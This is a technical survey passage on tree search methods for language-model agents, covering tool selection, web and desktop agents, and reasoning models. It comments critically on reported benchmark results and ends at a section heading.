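Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ToolTree*, changed MCTS so that a language model judges each tool call twice, once before the program makes the call and once after the result arrives. Every tool has a card that lists its purpose, its input and output types, and some example uses. One round of the search goes like this:

1. The program selects a leaf, using an adjusted UCT score.
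2. It lists the tools whose input types match the data available there. A tool that reads text from images, for example, needs an image.
3. It drafts arguments for each of these tools. The judge reads the card and the draft, then predicts how useful the call will be on a scale from 0 to 1. The program discards calls that score below 0.3 and keeps only the best of the rest.
4. It makes the selected call and stores the output in the new node.
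5. The judge scores the output from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.4, the program never extends that node.
6. Backpropagation updates the path with this second score.

The adjusted selection rule is

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ · r(s, a) · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here s is the node, a is the tool call, and Q is the average of the scores given after calls. N(s) and N(s, a) count visits, and λ is 1.4. The new term, r, is the score the judge gave before the call. Because r multiplies the exploration bonus, a call with r = 0.9 gets the same bonus after nine visits as a call with r = 0.3 after one. This earlier score affects how soon the search tries a tool but is not part of Q.

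The search runs for at most 60 rounds and stops earlier if the best value no longer improves. Unlike LATS on HotPotQA, it doesn't need feedback on whether an answer is correct, because the judge supplies all the rewards. But if the judge scores an answer wrongly, nothing else in the search can correct the score.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a photo of a road sign that reads "343 km" and a question asking how many miles it is from London to Paris. In the first round, the agent reads the text in the photo and answers "343 km", which the judge scores 0.2. By the fifth round, the search has added a tool that crops the photo to the number before reading it. The answer is still in kilometres, but the score rises to 0.5. By the tenth round, the search has added a unit converter, and the agent answers 213.75 miles for a score of 0.9.

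The judge's scores were generous. Multiplying 343 by 0.621371 gives 213.13, not 213.75, and a sharper picture of the number did not help the agent convert it to miles. The scores seem to depend more on whether the sequence of tools looked sensible than on whether the answer was right.

### How much ToolTree gains

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on benchmarks with fixed sets of tools (GTA and m&m) and with larger collections of web APIs. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. For GTA and m&m, the score is the average of four F1 scores, which cover choosing tools, filling in arguments, planning and execution. For the web API benchmarks, it is the average of the pass rate and the win rate. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with a baseline that the method wins.

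| Benchmark | Tools | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts | LATS | ToolTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 14 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 64.8 | 67.0 |
| m&m | 33 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| RestBench, film database | 143 in both parts of RestBench | 64.3 | – | 71.4 | 74.0 |
| RestBench, Spotify | 143 in both parts of RestBench | 57.0 | – | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| ToolBench | 16,464 | 57.9 | – | 66.6 | 69.0 |

The abstract reports an average gain of around 10% over the state of the art, which is close to ToolTree's lead over ReAct of 8.5 points on GTA and 11 on ToolBench. Its lead over LATS, the stronger baseline, is 1.3 points on Spotify and between 2 and 3 points on every other benchmark. (The paper lists higher averages for ToolTree on RestBench, 74.5 and 71.4, but these don't match the pass and win rates it reports.) The introduction describes ToolTree's 69.04 on ToolBench as a pass rate, but its actual pass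 rate was 61.3%, compared with 59.3% for LATS.

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method on GTA:

| Version | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolTree | 76.4 | 18,200 |
| No pruning before or after calls | 74.6 | 24,100 |
| No score before the call | 71.8 | 21,100 |
| No score after the call | 68.9 | 22,900 |
| Neither score | 66.7 | 24,300 |

These tests reportedly used GPT-4o, but 76.44 is exactly the planning score for GPT-4o mini in the main results. If the ablation used that measure, the search without either score did slightly worse than ReAct, which scored 68.3. Pruning mostly saved tokens, and the scores accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

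The judge's frequent errors lowered the search's success rate only slightly. On a sample of ToolBench tasks, GPT-4o made the wrong decision as judge 25.8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 39.4%. Correcting all the errors afterwards raised the success rate by only 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain came from restoring good calls that the judge had rejected, so wrong rejections did more harm than wrong approvals.

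With a poor judge, the search can still do worse than ReAct. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the ToolBench result fell from 69.0 to 46.5, below ReAct's 57.9. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it rose to 72.7.

### Retrieving tools before the search

ToolTree never searches through 16,464 APIs. As in ToolLLM, a retriever first selects a short list, here of 20 APIs for each task, and the tree contains only those. Yang and colleagues tested three retrievers on ToolBench. RoBERTa and Contriever are neural networks that compare meanings, and BM25 matches keywords. These are the results for the instructions that needed several API packages from one narrow collection:

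| Retriever | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts | ToolTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 76.2 | 82.8 |
| Contriever | 72.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| BM25 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

ToolTree scored highest with every retriever, but its score with BM25 was barely above ReAct's with RoBERTa. Yang and colleagues write that weaker retrieval hurt ToolTree least, but in these results it lost 8.6 points between the best and worst retrievers, while ReAct lost 3.6. A search can only choose among the retrieved tools, so it helps less when the right one is missing.

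An appendix tests how ToolTree copes as the library grows. It starts with the 14 GTA tools and adds up to 10,000 others.

| Tools in the library | Tools available to the search | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 55.9 |
| 24 | 24 | 55.7 |
| 114 | 20 | 55.2 |
| 1,014 | 20 | 54.8 |
| 10,014 | 20 | 54.3 |

The loss is only 1.6 points, or 2.9% of the starting score. But the added tools came from unrelated domains, which made them easy to exclude, and the search never had more than 24 tools to choose from. The test mainly shows that the retriever could find 14 relevant tools among thousands of irrelevant ones. A library with 50 similar hotel-booking tools would be harder.

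Tree search can also retrieve the tools. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a call would succeed, how long it would take and how useful its result would be. MCTS then uses these predictions to choose a tool without making any real calls. If a user uploads a film poster and asks who directed the film, the model predicts that a search by title will fail because no title is available, so MCTS chooses a tool that accepts images.

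When the search assumed that every call would work instead of using the predictions, the share of selected tools that failed rose from 4.1% to 28.3%. For the most complex instructions, Lookahead-R ranked tools only slightly better than ToolGen, a model trained to generate tool names directly. It scored 91.4 against ToolGen's 90.2 on the ToolBench ranking measure, which has a maximum of 100. ToolGen did better on instructions that needed a single tool, scoring 92.7 against 89.8.

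### Why LATS struggled with 61 tools

Most ToolBench tasks need only a few calls. Chittepu and colleagues built ML-Tool-Bench (December 2025, revised November 2026) to test much longer plans. It uses 15 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive modeling competitions. An agent has 61 tools for loading data, filling in missing values, creating new columns, training models and making predictions, and a complete solution takes 20 or more calls.

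ReAct often failed to recover from a mistake. In one failed run, it made 12 calls and stopped while still preparing the data. LATS can return to an earlier step, but its evaluator has to process a record that grows with every call, and its scores became inconsistent. In one failed LATS run, a branch had already trained a model, but the evaluator gave higher scores to branches that had made less progress, and the search ended without a valid set of predictions.

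The tools also produce objects that don't fit in a prompt, such as a table with 10,000 rows, so Chittepu and colleagues let the agent refer to objects by name. For example, the agent can use one tool to load a file and store the table as `train`, then another to clean `train`.

Names also make branches reversible. Each node stores only the objects its own call produced, and the agent can use any object stored on the path from the root to that node. If one branch fills the gaps in `train` with the median and another deletes the incomplete rows, each keeps its own version, and the original stays in the parent node. The program therefore has nothing to undo if the first branch fails. This works because the call results stay in the program's memory.

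### Stage-wise rewards and hidden tools

Chittepu and colleagues divided the work into ten stages, from loading the training data to writing the final predictions, and used these stages in two ways.

In the first method, MCTS receives a reward for each completed stage. A program checks the stored objects, for example to confirm that a table has no missing values left, so the search doesn't depend on a language model's evaluation. Each reward counts once per trajectory and only if all earlier stages are complete. The reward for training a model is larger if the model predicts well.

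The second method runs a separate search for each stage and shows the agent only that stage's tools, which is called tool masking. When a stage ends, the program carries every solution it found into the next stage, up to a depth limit, because the quickest way to clean the data may not lead to the best model.

Each method ran ten times per task. The table gives medians over the 15 tasks. A run is valid if it produces usable predictions, and the percentile is where those predictions would have placed in Kaggle's public ranking.

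| Method | Valid runs, GPT-4o | Percentile, GPT-4o | Valid runs, GPT-4.1 mini | Percentile, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.6 | 30% | 0 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.2 | 20% | 0 |
| MCTS, rewarded only for a trained model or final predictions | 60% | 7.1 | 10% | 0 |
| MCTS with stage-wise rewards | 80% | 9.4 | 70% | 14.4 |
| Separate stages with hidden tools | 70% | 17.1 | 80% | 16.3 |

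The headline result is that separate stages beat LATS by 9.93 percentile points with GPT-4o, which is the difference between their medians of 17.10 and 7.17. The median gain per task was only 0.01 points, and separate stages did better on eight tasks, worse on six and the same on one. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4.1 mini, where separate stages did better on 12 tasks and tied on the other three.

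Besides their rewards, the new methods had another advantage over LATS and ReAct: when a stage failed, the agent received an explanation, for example that some columns still contained text. These explanations can't account for the whole improvement, because the MCTS version without stage-wise rewards also received them and did poorly.

The second method depended on hiding tools. On five tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, showing all 61 tools at every stage reduced the median share of valid runs from 80% to 30%, and the median percentile from 21.1 to 0. With stage-wise rewards and every tool visible, the search reached 70% valid runs and the 17th percentile on the same tasks, so hiding tools isn't the only way to make it work.

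Both methods were also cheaper than LATS. Ten runs on each of the five tasks cost $75 with LATS, $22 with separate stages, $19 with stage-wise rewards and $7 with ReAct.

### How much people had to know in advance

These remedies contain a lot of human knowledge about the task. Chittepu and colleagues knew that a Kaggle solution usually goes from loading to cleaning to training, and wrote a check for every stage. A coding agent assigned tools to the stages, and one of the authors corrected its mistakes. The search still had to select a way to fill the gaps, the columns to create and the model to train, but it didn't have to find the workflow.

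The stages can also exclude good solutions. One stage requires the agent to combine the training and test data before cleaning. An agent that cleaned the two tables separately could still solve the task, but it would earn no rewards after the second stage.

Tree of Thoughts also relied on steps designed by hand. A company that processes thousands of similar insurance claims could reasonably write such steps and checks, but they would be much harder to write for an open-ended request, where working out the steps is part of the problem.

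Chittepu and colleagues also tried a simpler solution for these tasks, letting GPT-4.1 mini write ordinary Python code and revise it up to ten times after seeing the results. This beat every search method on each of six tasks. Across the six, 90% of its runs were valid, compared with 65% for separate stages, and its median percentile was 32.5, compared with 20.8. The model could use far more operations in code than the 61 tools offered, and Chittepu and colleagues note that it may have seen Kaggle solutions in training.

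### CheMatAgent: training the planner

Another approach is to change the model instead of the search. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 137 tools for chemistry and materials science tasks, such as looking up compounds and predicting reactions. They split the agent into a planning model that chooses the tool and an execution model that writes its arguments, because the two steps require different knowledge.

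After a retriever narrows the tool library, MCTS searches only over the planner's choices. If a call fails, the execution model uses the error message to correct the arguments, so the search need not abandon a branch over a typing mistake. The program also removes sibling nodes with identical results and prompts the planner for options that differ from those already tried. Li and Tao (2026) report in *LiTS* that a lack of this kind of variety, rather than poor reward quality, limits tree search when the number of possible actions is infinite.

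Two evaluators guide the search, one scoring each step and the other scoring the final answer. To train the step evaluator, Wu and colleagues gave a step the label 1 if it matched the reference sequence of tool calls and 0 if it didn't. They trained the answer evaluator on a mixture of GPT ratings and an automatic check of the calls.

They tested the system on 200 questions that each require several tools, with GPT-4o deciding whether an answer matched the reference. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

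| Training | Tree search | Questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15.0 |
| One model trained to choose tools and write arguments | No | 55.0 |
| Execution model only | Yes | 29.2 |
| Execution model and planner | Yes | 69.5 |
| Same, with more varied examples for the planner | Yes | 72.3 |
| Same, with trained evaluators | Yes | 72.2 |

Training the planner helped most, raising the pass rate by 40 points. Search probably helped too, since the trained system with search beat the single trained model by 14.5 points, although part of that gap may come from splitting the agent in two. Search helped models without this training much less. It raised GPT-4o mini from 58.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance with 200 questions, and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57%.

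At first, the planner scored its own steps and GPT-4o scored the final answers. Using small trained models for both tasks didn't change the pass rate, so the practical benefit is that the search no longer needs GPT-4o.

The training carried over to materials science to some extent. After Llama trained only on general chemistry questions, its F1 score for choosing tools in multi-step materials science questions rose from 29.6 to 75.0 without any search. GPT-4o mini scored 49.4.

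### Finding the right tool and not using it

All these systems assume that the agent will use a good tool once it has found one. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 shopping-related tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent describes what it needs, receives up to 30 matching tools, and can retrieve more at any time. Even the shortest solution takes five to nine calls, because the agent has to find intermediate facts, such as an order number, before it can look up the answer.

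Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten models tested, solving 77.1% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. Most failures were not due to retrieval. When an agent made an unproductive call during a failed run, it had already retrieved at least one tool that would have moved the task forward in 78.0% of cases. The figure was 71.1% when Liu and colleagues replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones.

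Agents tended to choose from the tools they had retrieved most recently, and 74.1% of unproductive calls were to those tools. The useful tool had often appeared more than two retrievals earlier. But in 42.5% of cases, a useful tool appeared again after the agent had gone off track, and the agent still often ignored it, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took an unproductive step and never made progress again. In principle, a tree search could return to the last productive step and try another tool from the list. The main experiments don't test this, but they do test a simpler remedy, in which the program prompts the agent to keep exploring whenever it is about to stop with a wrong answer. With some tools blocked, up to five of these reminders improved most models by less than 5 points.

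A tree search would also need an evaluator that detects when a step has gone wrong. This is hard when a broken tool returns a plausible value instead of an error message. Agents passed such values on to later calls in 42.2% of cases, but never passed on explicit error messages. An evaluator given the same output could make the same mistake.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it narrows | What it needs | How it can fail |
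|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The whole library, to a short list | Clear descriptions or a trained retriever | It leaves out a necessary tool |
| Type checks | The list, to tools that can run now | Defined input and output types | It admits tools that accept the data but do the wrong thing |
| Pruning | The possible calls, to the promising ones | An accurate judge | It discards a good call |
| Decomposition | The tools, to those for the current stage | Known stages and a way to check each one | It rules out solutions that take a different route |
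| Training | The model's own suggestions | Practice tasks and a way to score them | It may not carry over to unfamiliar tools |

Retrieval is hard to avoid with thousands of tools. But the PlanBench-XL results suggest that a better retriever would prevent fewer than half of the unproductive calls, at least in a benchmark where the agent can search repeatedly.

Type checks use little computation and don't depend on anyone's judgment. How much they help ToolTree is unknown, because Yang and colleagues applied them to every method they compared. They should help weaker models most. In PlanBench-XL, 51.7% of GPT-5.4 mini's calls were invalid, compared with 0.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A call was invalid if, for example, an argument didn't match or the agent didn't have the required input yet.

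In ToolTree's ablation, pruning saved a quarter of the tokens without lowering the score, but the judge was fairly capable. Pruning is riskier with a weak judge. In that case, it would be safer to let low scores postpone a call, as the UCT rule does, than to discard the call permanently.

Decomposition and training had the largest effects, but they require the most preparation, and neither depends on tree search. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage a large tool library by itself, without a tree. The model first receives a list of servers, which are groups of related tools. It opens the relevant servers, reads the names of their tools, and loads full descriptions only for the tools it selects. It then calls those tools from a Python program, which keeps intermediate results out of the prompt,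 much as named objects do in ML-Tool-Bench.

For each of about 300 training tasks, GPT-5 wrote a list of criteria, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and based its answer on their output. A smaller model scored every attempt against that list. This method requires less human knowledge than the Kaggle stages, because nobody has to specify the order of the steps. Gupta and colleagues report that the trained model approached the performance of much larger agents.

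## Does tree search still help agents that use the web, computers and code?

Tree search has continued to improve agents in tests from 2024 to 2026, but it usually takes several times as much computation, and switching to a better model can help more. It also depends on reversibility, the agent's ability to return to an earlier state and try another branch. After pure reasoning or a Wikipedia search, the agent can go back by restoring the earlier text, but that doesn't undo sending a message or buying a plane ticket. Agents that work on ordinary websites, computers and code therefore need another way to go back.

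### Three ways to return to an earlier state

| Method | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset and replay | The program resets the environment and repeats the actions that led to the earlier state | Every return repeats the whole path | The same actions may lead somewhere else the second time |
| Snapshot | The program saves a copy of the state and loads it again | Storage, and access to the whole system | The copy leaves out anything beyond that system, such as an email that has already gone out |
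| Prediction | A model predicts what each action would do, and the agent acts only after the search | Extra model calls for every prediction | The search may rely on a false prediction |

Replay gets slower as the tree gets deeper. Returning to 20 pages that are an average of three clicks from the start takes 60 clicks, plus the resets. Replay also repeats side effects. If a path includes a purchase that the reset doesn't cancel, the agent buys the product again.

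Snapshots work well for code because a program can copy a folder of files and run each branch in its own copy. The named objects in ML-Tool-Bench do much the same for tables in memory. But an agent can't take a snapshot of an airline's booking system, because nobody outside the airline can copy it.

Prediction, which RAP and SPIRAL use, is the only one of the three that leaves the environment untouched during the search.

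### Best-first search on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used reset and replay on two benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena. They returned to pages this way because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Both benchmarks contain working copies of popular kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum, which researchers host themselves and can reset. Many VisualWebArena tasks also require the agent to understand images.

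Their best-first search keeps a list of pages to explore:

1. The program takes the page with the highest priority from the list, and a model scores it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has used its budget of 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found so far.
3. Otherwise, the model writes 20 suggestions for the next action, and the program keeps the five most common.
4. The program adds the resulting pages to the list. Each one has its parent's score as its priority until the search reaches it, because scoring it immediately would require more resets.

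The program scores a page by averaging 20 judgments from GPT-4o. Each judgment uses the screenshots to rate the agent as successful (1), unsuccessful but on the right track (0.5), or failed (0). For example, eight ratings of 1, eight of 0.5 and four of 0 give the page a score of (8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 0.6.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with a limit of five actions per task.

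| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 910 | GPT-4o | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| WebArena | 812 | GPT-4o | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| WebArena | 812 | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 10.1 |

The gains with GPT-4o are 3.8 and 2.3 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Letting the agent take more actions without search didn't help as much. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o solved 19.8% of tasks when it could take 30 actions without search.

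However, other improvements had larger effects. On WebArena, an agent with a better-designed representation of each page solved 43.1% of tasks without this search. Koh and colleagues expect that such improvements could be combined with search, but didn't test this.

In further tests on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a search budget of five pages, and 37.0% with a budget of 20. Judging each page once, instead of averaging 20 judgments, lowered the score from 37.0% to 28.5%. A single judgment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many pages tie. Averaging separates them and also reduces random errors. When the search used the benchmark's own check for which pages were successful, it solved 43.5%, so better evaluation could have added several percentage points.

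A fairer baseline runs the agent several times and lets the same evaluator pick the best trajectory. Its success rate reached about 30% after seven runs and then stopped improving. A search with a budget of five pages takes about as much computation as five runs, and it solved 32.0%. With equal computation, the search therefore solved about four more tasks out of 200, which is weak evidence that the tree helps. The full search led by a clearer seven points, but it needed more computation.

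With a budget of 20 pages, the agent may make up to 20 times as many model calls as without search. The greater concern is exploring a real site, where the agent might place an order just to see the next page. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognize actions that are hard to undo, or listing forbidden pages by hand, so that the search never explores those branches.

### Agent Alpha: keeping the best result instead of the average

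*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applied MCTS to OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use desktop programs such as a spreadsheet, an image editor and an email client. The paper changed both the selection rule and the evaluation.

Standard MCTS averages the results below a node, but Agent Alpha uses the highest score. Suppose three attempts that start with the same click score 0.9, −0.5 and −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average is about −0.07, which makes the click look useless, even though one attempt nearly completed the task. The agent needs only one path that works, so Agent Alpha gives the click a value of 0.9.

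The full selection rule is

score(v, a) = Q_max(v, a) + c · √( Σ_b N(v, b) / (N(v, a) + 1) )

Here v is the node, a is the action, Q_max is the highest score found below that action, c sets the amount of exploration, and the sum counts the visits to all of the node's actions. Unlike UCT, the rule has no logarithm, so the bonus for a rarely tried action grows much faster. With c = 1, the bonus for an action visited once doubles from 2.2 to 4.5 when total visits rise from 10 to 40. Under UCT, it would rise only from 1.5 to 1.9.

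The faster growth is useful because a maximum can never fall. If the evaluator mistakenly gives a page a value of 0.9, later failures don't lower that value, and only the exploration bonus can lead the search elsewhere. LATS has the opposite weakness on HotPotQA, where a node's value can only fall.

To make such mistakes less likely, the evaluator scores all the children of a node together. It uses one prompt to describe what changed on the screen after each action, and another to compare the results and score each one. The program also removes near-duplicate actions before adding the rest to the tree. For example, it counts clicks on the same button two pixels apart as one action.

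Tang and colleagues prove that their search needs fewer attempts when the model's reflections predict the evaluator's scores well. But the proof is for a rule based on averages with a logarithmic bonus, not the rule above, which the program uses.

With GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha solved 77.3% of OSWorld tasks. Agent S3, the best of the other systems compared, makes ten complete attempts and selects the best one, and it solved 72.6%. On tasks involving several applications, Agent S3 led 63.9% to 59.1%. The two systems used different models, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the search.

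Another test gave both systems GPT-5 mini:

| System | Tasks solved (%) | Average time per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S3, best of three attempts | 54.3 | 313 seconds |
| Agent Alpha | 64.3 | 1,117 seconds |
| Agent Alpha, with children scored separately | 58.0 | – |
| Agent Alpha, with average values | 45.4 | – |

Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 failed. The overall success rates imply that Agent Alpha failed about 20 that Agent S3 solved, so the net gain is unlikely to be luck. But Agent Alpha took 3.6 times as long, although the abstract describes the comparison as using equivalent compute. Agent S3 had only three attempts, so the result doesn't show how many tasks it would have solved in the same time.

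With average values, Agent Alpha did worse than Agent S3, so tree search alone was not enough. In their survey, Wei and colleagues similarly recommend maximum values when a result is either right or wrong, as with code, and averages when scores vary a lot, as in maths.

Tang and colleagues list three main causes of the remaining failures: errors in rebuilding an earlier state of the computer, loss of information on long tasks, and missing knowledge of particular programs.

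### Search inside a single response

All of these systems manage the tree outside the model. Some newer models do part of the search within a single response, because reinforcement learning has trained them to reason at length before they answer. They may try an approach, find a mistake, and start again with another. If a model does this well enough, an outer program that manages branches may add little.

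Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. An early version, R1-Zero, learned without any worked solutions. The program sampled a group of answers to each question and used fixed rules to check them, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

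where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. R1-Zero began to check and reconsider its own reasoning during this training, and it solved 77.9% of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition.

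DeepSeek also tried MCTS early in the project and abandoned it. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting how far the search could extend each node left it stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to score unfinished answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts in a case study of the project that the value model was hard to train, so DeepSeek's language model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

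The group scores avoid this problem because they only require checking finished answers. Guo and colleagues note that predicting the final reward from an unfinished answer is inherently difficult when the only feedback comes at the end.

Their failed attempt used search to train a model, so search may still help a finished one. The failure doesn't rule out tree search in training either. *DeepSearch* (2025) built MCTS into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on several maths benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

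*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the search that models performed in their written reasoning as they played a game against one another. Models that built larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also built larger trees and won more at its high effort setting than at medium. The effort setting may change more than tree size, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. As the title indicates, the models' planning was short-sighted.

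A model can explore many ideas within a response without changing anything in the world, so it has nothing to undo. But it can't observe the result of an action it hasn't taken. It may reason at length about which of two web pages contains an answer, but it still has to open one to find out.

Few tests add an outer tree search to a reasoning model while holding total computation equal. Wei and colleagues point out that the amounts of computation reported in different papers are also hard to compare, because the figures don't separate the effects of model size, evaluation and hardware. They propose reporting the computation used to generate, evaluate and check answers separately, along with the total time.

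Tests with a fixed number of tokens show that a larger budget doesn't always help a tree search. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that a search modeled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became less accurate at large budgets on GSM8K and the Game of 24. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila and Maurya (2026) tested two methods on maths problems with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One method, which merges branches with similar meanings, found candidate solutions efficiently but discarded so many unexplored paths that it eventually had none left to try, even with budget remaining. These tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models.

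### TreeFlex: the model chooses where to resume

LATS and Agent Alpha use a formula to choose which node to extend. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, instead trained the model to make that choice. They argue that a node's usefulness depends on what the search has found in other branches, which a separate score for each node can't capture. A score also doesn't specify what the program should do at the chosen node.

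The same model alternates between two roles. In the Reflection role, it reads a short summary of every node, chooses one to resume, and writes an instruction for the next piece of work. The program then restores that node's saved state. In the Execution role, the model receives only the path to that node and works with the usual tools until it saves a new node or proposes a solution. Back in the Reflection role, it can accept the proposal or return the search to any earlier node.

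For example, an agent that repairs software might reproduce a bug, save that state, and try a fix. If the fix fails its tests, the agent can return to the saved state and try a different fix. The program restores a snapshot of the code, which removes the failed fix from the files, and leaves the failed attempt out of the text that Execution reads.

Li and colleagues train the model with a version of the group scores used for DeepSeek-R1. A complete search, with all its branches, counts as one answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Successful searches incur penalties for invalid tool calls and, in research tasks, for work outside the current instruction. The model receives no reward for branching or for choosing a particular node.

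TreeFlex was tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents, using a model with 4 billion parameters. FoldAgent, one of the baselines, sends subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. The figures are percentages for 150 questions, with eight attempts at each.

| Method | Average accuracy before training | Average accuracy after training | Solved at least once in eight attempts, after training |
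|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.2 | 41.5 | 56.0 |
| FoldAgent | 33.1 | 42.8 | 55.3 |
| TreeFlex | 43.6 | 48.8 | 66.0 |

Training improved ReAct and TreeFlex by about the same amount, so TreeFlex's lead of roughly seven points came from the way it organizes the work. ReAct's token limit explains little of the gap, because raising it from about 32,000 to 254,000 tokens improved accuracy by only 1.2 points in Li and colleagues' test.

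TreeFlex also used more computation, with 30.4 searches and page reads per attempt, compared with 5.4 for ReAct. A majority vote over five ReAct attempts used 27.0 searches and page reads and reached 44.0%, 4.8 points below a single TreeFlex attempt. A vote over eight ReAct attempts, which generated more text in total than one TreeFlex attempt, reached 44.8%. These results are better evidence for tree search than most comparisons provide, because ReAct was given a similar or greater amount of computation. ReAct's repeated attempts mostly returned to the same documents, and eight of them together read about a third of the relevant ones, as many as one TreeFlex attempt.

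TreeFlex solved 13.4% of the questions that ReAct never solved in a separate run, compared with 3.9% for ReAct. On the easiest questions, TreeFlex led by only about two percentage points.

Li and colleagues also used a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests.

| System | Solved before training (%) | Solved after training (%) | Minutes per attempt after training |
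|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 31.7 | 43.3 | 6.4 |
| FoldAgent, with a prompt that asks for small steps | 49.5 | 45.2 | 10.0 |
| TreeFlex | 51.1 | 54.9 | 29.3 |

TreeFlex had the best results on this benchmark, but they are less convincing than those on BrowseComp-Plus. Before training, a better prompt brought FoldAgent within two points of TreeFlex. Training then made that version of FoldAgent worse, because it was rewarded only if it formally declared the task finished, while the final test graded its code either way. All the systems had the same time limit, but after training TreeFlex spent about three to five times as long on each attempt as the two versions of FoldAgent. Li and colleagues didn't include a plain ReAct agent here, and they trained each version only once, so another training run might give a different result.

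### TreeSeeker: continue, explore or go back

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a training-free method for web research. The method divides a question into subgoals and builds a tree for each. The first branches are different ways to find the information, such as searching official statistics or checking a map. In each round, a model chooses one of three options for every unfinished subgoal that is ready to work on: continue a promising branch, explore an alternative, or prune a branch and return to an earlier point.

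The model rates each operation as low, medium or high in value, uncertainty and risk. The program converts these ratings to 0, 1 and 2 and computes

score = value + uncertainty − risk

Suppose continuing the current branch has high value, low uncertainty and high risk, so it scores 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. If exploring a new source has medium value, high uncertainty and low risk, it scores 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, so the agent explores. Shi and colleagues call this a textual version of the upper confidence bound behind UCT. But this score doesn't count visits, so a branch's uncertainty falls only if the model's judgment changes.

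When the agent prunes a branch, it keeps a short note on what went wrong. In one example, the agent kept confusing prefectures with counties in the Chinese region of Xinjiang while following a branch. It stopped, recorded the confusion, and went back to revise its approach.

Shi and colleagues tested TreeSeeker on three sets of hard research questions. They used random samples of 100 questions from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and averaged three runs. Flash-Searcher also divides a question into subgoals but follows a fixed schedule. All systems in this table used GPT-5.2, and the figures are percentages.

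| System | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | 31.0 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| IterResearch | 44.0 | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| Flash-Searcher | 50.7 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| TreeSeeker | 56.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 |

LATS came last on all three, far behind IterResearch, which follows a single line of research and regularly rebuilds its notes. Even with a modern model, LATS wasn't competitive on this kind of task.

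TreeSeeker leads Flash-Searcher by 3 to 6 points. Two of the three sets have only 100 questions, so a gap that small could be due to chance, although TreeSeeker also led on all three with GPT-4.1. It used fewer tokens and tool calls than Flash-Searcher, so extra computation doesn't explain the lead.

Shi and colleagues also tested TreeSeeker on XBench-DeepSearch with parts removed. Without the value, uncertainty and risk ratings, the score fell from 56.3% to 52.0%, and the agent explored more and continued promising branches less. When it could only continue existing branches, the score fell to 48.0%. Pruning made up only about 5% of the full version's operations, so the drop to 48.0% may come more from losing the ability to open new branches than from losing the ability to abandon old ones.

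### Searching over whole programs

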